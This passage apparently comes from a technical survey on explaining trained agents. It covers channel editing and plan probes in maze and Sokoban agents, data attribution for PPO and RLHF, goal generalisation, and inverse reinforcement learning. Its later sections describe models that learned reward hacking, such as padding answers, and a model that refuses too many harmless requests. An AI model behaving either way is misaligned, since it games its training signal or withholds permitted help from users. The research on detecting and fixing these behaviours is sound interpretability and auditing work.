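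About halfway through the network, the maze is represented as 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, known as channels. In 11 of them, Mini and colleagues saw that high numbers marked the position of the cheese. To test whether the agent used those numbers, they replaced them with numbers recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely action at the dividing point changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

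They then edited the channels by hand. Raising a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, past the real cheese. This did not always work, especially for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues measured success by the average probability per step that the agent would take the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, an agent would follow the whole of a ten-step path less than 3 per cent of the time.

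Putting real cheese on the chosen square worked better than either edit. The agent must therefore have tracked the cheese in other ways that Mini and colleagues had not found. If an engineer edited the 11 channels and the agent still turned left, the cheese could have been the reason.

Some of their other edits worked in only one direction. They recorded how the network's activity changed when they added cheese to a maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time did not make the agent more likely to. They found a similar difference for the corner, but adding it made the agent more drawn to the corner, while subtracting it did not make the agent less drawn there. If the network simply had one adjustable strength for each goal, both adding and subtracting should have changed the agent's behavior.

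### Plans in Sokoban

A goal alone doesn't explain why the agent makes a particular move on the way to it. In Sokoban, an agent may have to walk away from a box to get behind it and push it several steps later. Bush and colleagues looked for such plans with linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict something from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen.

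The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the board, so the information was in the network. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predicted routes became more accurate, which suggests that the agent was still working on its plan during the wait.

To check that the agent used the plan, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed the network's activity so that it represented "never" along the short route and the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with probes that had not been trained. The table gives the success rates for 200 levels of each kind:

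| Layer edited | Agent's route | Untrained probe | Box's route | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Untrained probes also sent the agent the long way fairly often, and their results varied widely between probes. The evidence is therefore the gap between the columns, which is large for the agent's route but only about 25 points for the box's route in the first layer.

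Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another Sokoban agent of the same design and found they could read its plan without probes. Its network has 96 channels, and they identified 59 that hold parts of the plan. In a channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Some channels hold moves more than ten steps away, so the agent can plan to push two boxes across the same square in different directions at different times.

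When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 per cent. They also tried to change the agent's action by editing channels, which worked 88.1 per cent of the time when they edited those for both the boxes and the agent. Editing only the box channels worked 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for a probe. They think probes do worse because probes also pick up channels that only correlate with the plan.

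This method uses the weights and activity of a trained agent, so an explanation doesn't require retraining. An engineer who wants to know why the agent stepped away from a box can identify the push it plans to make later, remove that push from the plan and check whether the agent still steps away. Unlike a belief map, this plan is part of how the agent chooses its actions.

The network also shows how someone can infer the wrong reason from a reward, even when the agent behaves as the reward encourages. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in Sokoban, and it tends to take short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network extends possible routes from the boxes and the targets a few squares at a time, and usually chooses the first route to connect. Short routes connect sooner, so the agent can favour them without comparing lengths, and the numbers in the plan channels don't reflect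 a route's length. By exploiting this, Taufeeque and colleagues got the agent to take the longer of two routes, which an agent that compared lengths would have rejected.

The penalty per step may well be why training produced a network that works this way, but the network does not use that penalty when it chooses a route. This fits Turner's view of reward, although an agent that has played only one game is weak evidence about whether a broadly trained one would come to pursue reward.

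Sokoban also makes plans unusually easy to find, because the network's grids line up with the squares of the board. Even so, Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network of a different design, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Editing a channel can show that the agent relies on it, but not which training levels led it to do so.

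## Tracing an action back to the training that produced it

Suppose an engineer wants to know which training experiences made a self-driving car swerve at parked vans. Researchers call this problem data attribution. The most direct test is to remove some experiences from the training data, train the car again and see whether it still swerves. Testing one experience at a time could take millions of training runs, so researchers either remove experiences in large groups or estimate the effect of removing them without retraining.

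### Retraining without part of the data

In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (2023), Deshmukh and colleagues removed experiences in groups. Their agents learn offline from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of observations, actions and rewards. *TREX* (2026) points out that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences, so a single data point is often too small a unit to explain it.

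A reproducibility study with the same main title, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, sets out the method in five steps:

1. A neural network turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar trajectories get similar numbers.
2. A clustering algorithm sorts the trajectories into groups.
3. The method combines the embeddings in a dataset into one that represents the whole dataset.
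4. For each group, it trains a new policy on all the data except that group.
5. To explain an action, it looks for groups whose removal changes the action. If there are several, it favours the one whose removal changes the dataset's embedding least.

In one test, an agent had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a green square without entering a red one. It learned from 60 trajectories, which the method sorted into ten groups. When Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues repeated the test, removing a group changed the agent's action about 7 per cent of the time on average, close to the 8 per cent in the original test. One group accounted for half of the decisions. Removing it also lowered the estimated value of the starting state the most, from 0.307 to 0.287. But that group's share of the decisions had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points over five training runs, so an explanation based on a single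 run could easily be a different group.

Some groups had a recognisable theme, such as falling into lava or reaching the goal in the top right corner. Deshmukh and colleagues also claimed that a trajectory can influence a decision in a distant part of the grid, which a heat map of the current state could not show. The reproducibility study found partial support for both claims. It could not support another claim, that people can identify the trajectories responsible for a decision, because the original experiments were too limited. In the Atari game Q*bert, which the original paper did not test, removing one group raised the estimated value of the starting state instead of lowering it.

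Trajectories can also be too long to explain much. In a single trajectory, a driver may overtake a lorry and then take an exit, and only the overtaking may be relevant to the action being explained. Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore divide trajectories into shorter segments that each contain one kind of behaviour, and attribute actions to these segments.

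### Agents that collect their own data

Many agents learn online, collecting new data with each version of their policy. If a car had not clipped a van early in training, it might have driven differently afterwards and had different experiences. Removing one record therefore changes the later records too.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *A Snapshot of Influence* by examining one round of training at a time. They study proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each round. The agent first collects a batch of records with its current policy and then trains on that batch, so the data stay fixed within the round. Each record contains the state, the action, the reward, the probability the policy gave the action, the critic's value estimate and the estimated advantage.

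The method scores each record z by comparing two directions in which the network's weights θ could move:

influence of z = ∇f(θ) · ∇L(θ, z)

Here f is the log probability of the action being explained, and L is the quantity that training is meant to increase for record z. The full score sums this product over every update in the round that used the record.

Suppose a network has only two weights, and moving them in the direction (3, 1) makes swerving more likely. A record that pushes them in the direction (2, 0) scores 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6, so it made swerving more likely, while a record that pushes them in the direction (−1, 1) scores 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2, so it made swerving less likely. An engineer can also replace f with an estimate of the agent's return to find which records improved or worsened its overall performance.

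Hu and colleagues used the scores to follow how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. Early in training, the most influential records were ones in which slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, whatever the traffic was like. Later, they came from similar situations, in which the car was close behind another vehicle. Once the car had nearly finished learning, most scores were close to zero and the top records had no clear pattern. The explanation for a habit can therefore depend on which round of training the engineer examines, and the last round is probably the least informative.

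The most harmful records for return usually had inaccurate advantage estimates. In a small grid game, Hu and colleagues checked the estimates by running many simulations from the same state and action, and found that many harmful records rewarded a bad action or penalised a good one. When they removed harmful records in every round, agents needed 20 to 67 per cent fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing records at random made agents worse, so the scores contain information. However, this experiment tested the scores for return. The main evidence that the scores can explain a particular action is that the top records look sensible.

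### Effects over several rounds

A record that looks harmful within its own round can improve the agent after several more rounds. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for some records that steadied the spacecraft in Lunar Lander. Single-round scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

They define a record's influence as the change in the final result if one update had left the record out and training had then continued, including any changes in the data the agent collected. To estimate this without retraining, they follow the small difference Δ that leaving out the record would make to the weights. In each later round, an update changes it as follows:

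new Δ = A × (Δ before the update) + B × (Δ at the start of the round)

A describes how the update passes on an existing difference in the weights. An agent that started the round with slightly different weights would also have acted differently, and so trained on different data. B describes the effect of that change in data.

To test the estimates, Liu, Tang and colleagues removed sets of records, retrained simulated robots for two rounds with newly collected data, and compared the actual effects with the predictions. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions put the effects in exactly the right order. The correlation was 0.19 for a four-legged robot and 0.22 for a two-legged one, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later updates. Leaving out B made almost no difference and would greatly reduce the computation needed, but changes in the data have little time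 to build up over two rounds. The researchers warn that the effect of B may be larger in other settings.

Even these weak predictions were useful for choosing data. Agents trained without the worst-scoring records needed on average 42.8 per cent less new data to match ordinary training. Filtering removes many records at once, so it can help even if many of the individual scores are wrong. An explanation that attributes the car's swerving to one near miss depends on a single score, so an engineer should treat it as a guess until retraining confirms it.

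### Explaining a habit

Sometimes a pattern of actions needs explaining even though no single action does. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, give the example of a music service that plays "The Final Countdown" for 10 per cent of requests, although playing it once would be fine. They define a behaviour as any function m that takes a policy and returns a number, which is higher for policies that show the behaviour more strongly. For a car that tailgates, m could be the average probability that it doesn't slow down, over a fixed set of situations in which it is close behind another vehicle.

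The same idea can express a question with a foil. To ask why a car swerved instead of braking in situation o, one can use:

m(π) = π(swerve | o) − π(brake | o)

Rachum and colleagues propose replacing f with m in the influence score. A record that made swerving and braking equally more likely would then score zero, since it would not explain why the car chose one over the other. They have not implemented the method, but they provide a driving simulator for testing it. They also point out that the situations are hard to choose. If m measures overtaking by how often a car changes lanes 20 metres behind another vehicle, a car that always waits until it is 10 metres away will seem not to overtake.

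For a language model, the relevant training history includes the human comparisons that trained its reward model. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) try to find the comparisons responsible for a bad answer. They represent each answer by its features, the numbers in the reward model's last layer before the score. For each comparison, they subtract the rejected answer's features from the preferred answer's. They then look for a set of comparisons whose weighted average difference equals the bad answer's features. The method starts with the most similar comparison and adds others until the average matches. If no exact match is possible, it uses the closest average the comparisons can produce.

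The score is a weighted sum of the features, so a weighted average of comparisons that matches the bad answer's features also gives its score. For example, if the preferred answer won by 3 points in one comparison and by 2 in another, and the comparisons are weighted 0.6 and 0.4, the bad answer's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6. Liu, Xu and colleagues then make the reward model unlearn the comparisons they found and train the language model further on the prompts that produced bad answers, which they report improves the model.

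That improvement is weak evidence about the original cause. The bad answer's features are an average of the features of these comparisons, so unlearning the comparisons should lower its score whether or not they led the language model to write it. The method also assumes that the language model gave the answer because the reward model scored it highly. But a habit can appear in answers where the reward that caused it never applied, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

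### Agents trained to find coloured shapes

Besides looking at individual records, researchers can study the sequence of tasks an agent trained on. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether this sequence can predict what the agent will pursue in new situations. If it can, researchers could predict goal misgeneralisation instead of discovering it afterwards.

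Their agents saw 8 × 8 mazes as images, earned 1 point for reaching a goal object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it. The goal was black, blue or red and shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, with one copy for each of the eight black or red goals. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. They later trained another 190 agents in mazes that sometimes contained a second object that earned nothing, for a total of 298.

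They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, running 100 episodes for each pair. With a new colour, green, and two new shapes, there were 24 objects and 276 pairs. The training reward did not determine most of these choices. For example, if an agent had only ever seen a red cross, its reward gave it no reason to prefer a blue cross to a red ring.

The choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent chooses one object over the other:

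P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73 per cent of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent with circular preferences. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the more popular object in each of the rest. Excluding near-ties, they were correct for 89.73 per cent of these pairs.

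Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to other red objects, although one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to other diamonds. Of the shapes and colours, crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither had earned it any reward in the second stage. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and taught the agent less about the new one. For instance, an agent that learned to pursue another red object before training on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. The agent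 that already pursued red objects could earn reward by doing so, so its behavior needed less correction. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking".

### Predicting preferences from the training sequence

Brown and Young built a model, latent policy gradients, that predicts these preferences without simulating the agent's network of 4.8 million weights. It has ten adjustable numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object's value v is

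v = φ · Sw

where φ marks the object's colour and shape, and S is a table that sets how strongly training affects each feature and how much it spills over to others. Faced with one object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). With two objects, the choice depends on both values in the same way.

The model imitates each stage of training by taking 100 small steps that increase

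J = p + τh(p)

where p is the probability of reaching that stage's goal. The second term, τh(p), is largest when p is one half. It stops the value from rising forever, because J peaks when v = 1/τ. The next stage starts from the w that the last one produced.

The model has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, made up of 55 in S, τ and a starting value for w. Brown and Young adjusted them until the predictions came as close as possible to the agents' choices. With the best τ, 0.698, the model predicts that an agent will reach a goal with a value of 1.43 (1/0.698) about 81 per cent of the time. For an agent that trains on a red cross, the fitted S increases the value of being a cross about twice as much as the value of being red.

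When there is only one object and each stage runs until J stops rising, training on a goal moves w to the nearest point on a flat surface. That surface consists of all the settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ. This move is called a projection, and training on several goals is a series of projections.

A simplified example can reproduce what happened in the mazes. Suppose that every feature has the same influence, that all values start at zero and that each stage raises its goal's value to 2. Training on a red diamond then gives 1 to red and 1 to diamond. A red cross is now worth 1, so a second stage has to add only 1 more, half to red and half to cross:

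| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, diamond keeps its value, red gains value and cross ends up with half the value it has in the first row. This agent would prefer a black diamond to a black cross, even though its last goal was a cross. Swapping the order of the stages reverses that preference. If the first goal were a blue diamond, the two goals would have nothing in common and their order would not matter. In the experiments, too, order had a strong effect only when the goals shared a feature.

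Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the agents' actual choices, so lower is better:

| Version | Loss, all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | More popular object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
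| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Gives every outcome the same chance | 0.368 | 0.378 | Not applicable |

The model is accurate for its size. Fitting separate feature values to every agent's observed choices takes 2,980 numbers and only lowers the loss to 0.125. But part of the model's success comes from predicting when an agent will reach neither object. When Brown and Young counted only episodes in which an agent reached one of the two, the model's accuracy fell to 79.0 per cent.

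The table's second row shows that ignoring the order of the stages hardly makes the predictions worse, although order was supposed to be part of the explanation. On agents not used for fitting, the difference in loss was about 0.002, less than the standard error of either result. One likely reason is that order rarely had a chance to matter. Of the 96 two-stage agents trained without a second object in the maze, only 40 had goals that shared exactly one feature. Including order helped more when models fitted only to one-stage agents had to predict two-stage ones. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet represent the effects of order correctly. So far, there is much stronger evidence that earlier goals matter than that their order does.

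All the agents used the same kind of network and the same algorithm, PPO, in one kind of maze, with at most two stages of training. Networks of this kind are known to favour shape over colour, so the preference for shape may not carry over to other kinds. Each training sequence also had only one agent. The general patterns are probably not due to chance, because many of the sequences were similar, but nobody knows how much a second agent with exactly the same training would differ from the first. The model predicts an agent's preferences from its training sequence alone, but its 57 numbers come from observing other agents in the same mazes. An engineer with a new kind of agent would have to train and test many of them before using the model.

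### A cause in the past and a reason in the present

Suppose the agent, trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, chooses a black diamond over a black cross. If agents trained only on the red cross choose the black cross, the first stage helps explain the choice. This explanation answers Dennett's question "how come?", and an engineer can use it to decide what to change in the next round of training.

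However, it does not identify what the agent was responding to when it made the choice. The network may have reacted to the diamond's outline, or to some detail of the pixels that the shapes happen to share. The ten numbers in the model do not show which, because Brown and Young fitted them to the agents' choices and not to activity inside their networks. The same training history also produced everything else the agent does, including both its left and right turns. Similarly, a childhood dog bite may explain why a person fears dogs, but when they cross the road to avoid one, their reason is the dog ahead.

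Even this limited kind of explanation depends on records that someone has to save during training:

| Question | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Which group of trajectories changed the action? | All the trajectories and the training code |
| Which records mattered in a given round? | That round's records and the weights at its start |
| Which records mattered several rounds later? | The records and weights for every update, the order of the updates and the learning rates |
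| Which human comparisons raised an answer's score? | The prompts, both answers, people's choices and the trained reward model |
| How did earlier tasks shape the agent's preferences? | The goal and other objects in each stage, and test results from similar agents |

The weights can take up the most space. At four bytes per weight, a copy of Brown and Young's network is about 19 megabytes. If the agent trains in one maze at a time, 3 million steps make about 11,700 rounds, so saving the weights once per round would take about 225 gigabytes. Saving them at each of the 40 updates in a round would take about 9 terabytes. To save space, developers can store the weights only occasionally, along with all the data and random seeds, and recalculate the updates in between when needed. This works only if rerunning the software gives the same results.

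PPO normally discards each batch of records after training on it, so engineers have to decide before training starts which records to keep. If they kept none, they can still put the finished agent in different situations and try to infer what it is pursuing from its choices.

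## Inferring the objective from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, much as economists infer what people want from what they buy. It doesn't require the training reward, which a developer may keep secret, or any records from training. It could also find a goal that nobody intended. For the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin, it might return a reward for running to the right.

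Engineers often use inverse reinforcement learning just to copy an expert, for example when a robot learns from demonstrations. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred reward doesn't need to be correct in this case, as long as the copy behaves well. Someone who wants to understand the agent needs a reward that matches what the agent is pursuing, which is much harder to get.

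### From choices to a reward

Inferring a reward requires an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, called a behavioural model. The simplest one is that the agent always takes the best action. Another, Boltzmann rationality, is that the agent makes mistakes, but makes costly ones less often than cheap ones:

P(a | s) ∝ e^(βQ(s, a))

Here the Q-values are calculated as if the agent acts optimally from the next step on, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. In a third common model, maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

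Suppose the swerving car is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, and its Q-values are 8.1 for swerving and 6.6 for going straight. It then swerves with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1.5), or 82 per cent. An observer who sees it swerve 82 times out of 100, and mistakenly go straight the other 18, can work backwards to the difference of 1.5 between the Q-values. If the car always took the best action, it would swerve every time, and the observer would learn only that swerving was better, not by how much.

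### What observation cannot settle

Suppose the observer has the right behavioural model and unlimited observations of the agent in one environment. Many rewards will still fit. Skalse and colleagues, whose work on safe changes to a reward came up earlier, prove exactly which changes the observer cannot detect:

| What the observer knows | Changes to the reward that make no difference |
|---|---|
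| The Q-values | Shifting reward between the possible outcomes of an action, if the average stays the same |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent | The same shifts, and potential shaping |
| The policy of an agent that takes only the best actions | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

A gamble with even odds illustrates the first row. A reward of 10 for winning and 0 for losing averages 5, and so does a reward of −90 for winning and 100 for losing. Both give the gamble the same Q-value, so someone who can read the Q-values still cannot tell whether the agent gets a higher reward for winning or for losing.

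The difference matters if the odds change. With a 90 per cent chance of winning, the two rewards average 9 and −71. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can have any average wherever the odds in a new environment differ from the old ones. A recovered reward is therefore not guaranteed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere. This result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's outcome, and the problem disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Watching the agent in several environments also helps.

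The second row shows that an observer cannot tell whether the agent at A gets 5 points for reaching B and loses them on leaving. The plain bonus at B from the earlier table, however, changes how much the agent loses by taking another route, and a Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes would show this.

The third row constrains the reward least. One can choose any value for each state, then set the rewards so that the agent's own actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions fall short. For example, the reward can be 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. If γ = 0.9 and the task never ends, every state is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The agent's action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and any other action is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent's behaviour is optimal. A reward like this can be built for any agent that acts predictably, so it doesn't explain why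 the agent acts as it does.

### When the assumed link is wrong

Real agents never match a behavioural model exactly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how far behaviour can depart from each of the three standard models before the inferred reward is wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error and concludes that a very mild departure can cause a very large error.

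Skalse and Abate simplify and rescale two rewards before comparing them, because a large numerical difference between rewards may not affect behaviour and a tiny one may reverse it. The resulting distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

A small departure can reverse the inferred preference, as a choice between left and right shows. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 goes left 51 per cent of the time, left is worth about 0.04 more to it than right. If some quirk lowers this to 49 per cent, the observer infers that right is worth 0.04 more. The behaviour has changed by only two percentage points, but an agent built to maximise the inferred reward would always go right, which is the worse choice.

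The observer can also be wrong about the discount factor, and Skalse and Abate include this error in their analysis. The drone in the earlier example prefers four coins to a treasure chest because the chest comes later. An observer who assumes that the drone does not discount would conclude that it values the chest less than the four coins, although the chest earns 4 points, the same as the four coins together.

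These theorems describe possible failures rather than typical ones. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors, but more accurate models reduced them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone cannot separate the behavioural model from the reward when both are being learned. A chess player who wants to win and plays well makes exactly the same moves as one who wants to lose but always chooses the worst move for losing, so watching more games would not distinguish them.

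Preferring the simpler account does not help either, because reversing both the player's aim and competence adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that some of the simplest accounts are empty, such as one in which the agent grabs immediate reward and gets 1 point for whatever it does. They conclude that an observer needs an assumption that does not come from the observations.

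Their subject was people, whose minds nobody designed. An engineer explaining a trained agent knows more, because the training algorithm suggests how the agent's behaviour should relate to its reward. But the algorithm describes what training is meant to produce, and the agent may have learned something else.

### A toxicity reward from two small models

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied the method to two small Pythia language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They had trained both with a known reward for avoiding toxic language, so they could check the recovered reward against it.

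The recovered reward is a weighted sum of numbers from inside a language model. The weights were adjusted so that non-toxic text, representing the model's output after training, scored well above toxic text, representing its output before training. An extra penalty applied whenever a toxic text scored above a non-toxic one.

According to the paper's abstract, the recovered rewards predict human preferences with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but the results section gives 84.15 per cent for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one. According to an appendix, the smaller model's reward recognised 99.2 per cent of non-toxic test sentences but only 50 per cent of toxic ones. With 250 sentences of each kind, its accuracy would be 74.6 per cent, which does not match the reported 84.15 per cent.

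All these figures measure agreement with human labels, not with the reward used in training. Both recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the true reward did, whereas a perfect copy would have repeated the true reward's mistakes. They probably did better because Joselowitz and colleagues fitted them to 1,500 sentences from a public dataset, which people had already labelled toxic or non-toxic. An ordinary toxicity classifier could have learned much the same from these sentences, even if there were no trained model to explain.

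Some of the other results do depend on the trained models. In one version of the experiment, the original training had barely changed how toxic the smaller model was. The reward recovered from that model rated every sentence as non-toxic, so it was only 50 per cent accurate. A failed recovery can therefore be a sign that the original training failed.

Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. On one benchmark, the smaller model's toxicity rate was 12.38 per cent before any reward training, 6.71 per cent after training on the true reward and 6.15 per cent after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the rates were 23.65, 22.16 and 22.29 per cent. Because the true reward had so little effect on the larger model, the similar result from the recovered reward is only weak evidence that the two rewards are alike.

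The recovered reward for the smaller model also missed differences that the true reward reflected. When Joselowitz and colleagues removed an insult from one sentence, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, but the recovered one rose only from 1.37 to 1.39. The larger model's recovered reward rose from −8.74 to −2.27.

Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward function recovered from the smaller model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these versions classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. They consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. It is less useful for explaining the model, because it leaves open whether the model's objective penalises insults or rewards polite language.

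### Comparing a model before and after training

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a formula for how reward training, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, should change a language model. The best possible result gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) · e^(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

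R(x, y) = β log(π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt

The reward is therefore high for answers that training made more likely. Because the constant is unknown, one can compare the rewards of answers to the same prompt, but not of answers to different prompts.

Beigi and colleagues assume that an auditor can collect answers from the original model and the trained one, but has no access to the reward or the training logs. They show a new network five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original. The network learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score, and these scores are the recovered reward.

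To test this, they trained versions of Llama-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on five known reward models. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards, and the introduction gives at least 0.89 in every case, but the rank correlations in the results range from 0.81 to 0.89. Their average of about 0.86 is still close agreement. Given two answers, the recovered and true rewards were higher for the same one 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

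They then retrained the original model on the recovered reward. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's answers to the first trained model's 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no preference. The probabilities the two models gave their answers matched less well. In one comparison, retraining closed only about half of the gap between the original model and the first trained model, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

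Beigi and colleagues split the reward into features to find out what it favours, which a correlation does not show. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. Each feature raises or lowers the score. To find features linked to reward hacking, they looked for those that raised the score much more than usual in examples of hacked answers. GPT-4o then read the passages where each feature was most active and labelled the feature.

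Twenty-two such features were found in a model that had learned to write overlong answers. They fell into four groups: needless elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. Nineteen were found in a model that refused too many harmless requests, and these covered refusal phrases, hedging and appeals to safety.

According to the abstract, the method identifies hacking features with more than 90 per cent precision, and the introduction gives the same figure for detecting hacked answers. Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct. The results section instead gives the chance that a random hacked answer gets a higher hacking score than a random normal one, which was 86 to 91 per cent. A summary of precision across all possible cut-offs was between 0.78 and 0.84. Precision may exceed 90 per cent at a strict cut-off, but these results do not show that it does. For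 overlong answers, measuring length alone also did fairly well, at 79 per cent compared with 88 for the features.

All three kinds of hacking in the tests were already well known. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the hacking it is meant to detect, and so may miss kinds that nobody has anticipated. An auditor who has 500 padded answers already knows that the model pads, and the features add detail about how it does so.

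### A reward that always fits

A more basic objection is that the formula gives a reward for any change in behaviour, whatever caused it. Suppose the original model opened 10 per cent of its answers with "Certainly", and the new one opens 40 per cent that way. With β = 1, the recovered reward for opening with "Certainly" is log(0.4 / 0.1) = 1.39, and for any other opening it is log(0.6 / 0.9) = −0.41. A model trained perfectly on these rewards would open with "Certainly" exactly 40 per cent of the time. But saying that the model does this because it values opening with "Certainly" only repeats the observation.

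If random damage to the model's weights made it stutter, the formula would likewise assign a high reward to stuttering, and the damaged model would count as pursuing it. Even a model that has only learned to imitate text has such a reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, the log-probability the model gives each token equals a reward plus a potential-shaping term.

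The fact that a reward fits an agent's behaviour is therefore no evidence that the agent pursues it. A recovered reward explains something only if it is simpler than the policy and predicts behaviour it wasn't fitted to. "The model prefers longer answers" could meet both conditions, because it is short and makes predictions that could prove wrong, such as that the model will pad its answers on new topics even where a short answer would be better.

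The rewards that Joselowitz and colleagues recovered do poorly on simplicity. The researchers chose a weighted sum because people can read its weights, but the weights apply to internal numbers that have no names. The simple summary, "avoid toxic language", came from labels the researchers supplied. The rewards did work on new sentences, but they predicted human labels, not what the trained model would write. The best evidence that the rewards capture the model's behaviour comes from retraining the smaller model.

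*IR³* does better, although its reward network has about 98 million parameters, far fewer than the language model's 7 billion but still too many to read. The groups of features are simple enough to read, but they cover only the part of the reward linked to hacking. The correlation between the recovered reward and the true reward is also evidence, because the formula does not guarantee it. If training had taught the model something unrelated to the true reward, the correlation would have been poor. An auditor cannot make this check if the true reward is secret.

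The retraining test is weaker evidence, because a reward that merely restates the change in behaviour would pass it perfectly. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on preferred answers without building a separate reward, came slightly closer to the trained model than *IR³* did.

Beigi and colleagues also trained the models not to use the hacking features. The most effective version of this training reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. The features evidently help fix the problem, but this doesn't show that they describe what the model had been pursuing, because penalising refusal phrases should reduce refusals either way.

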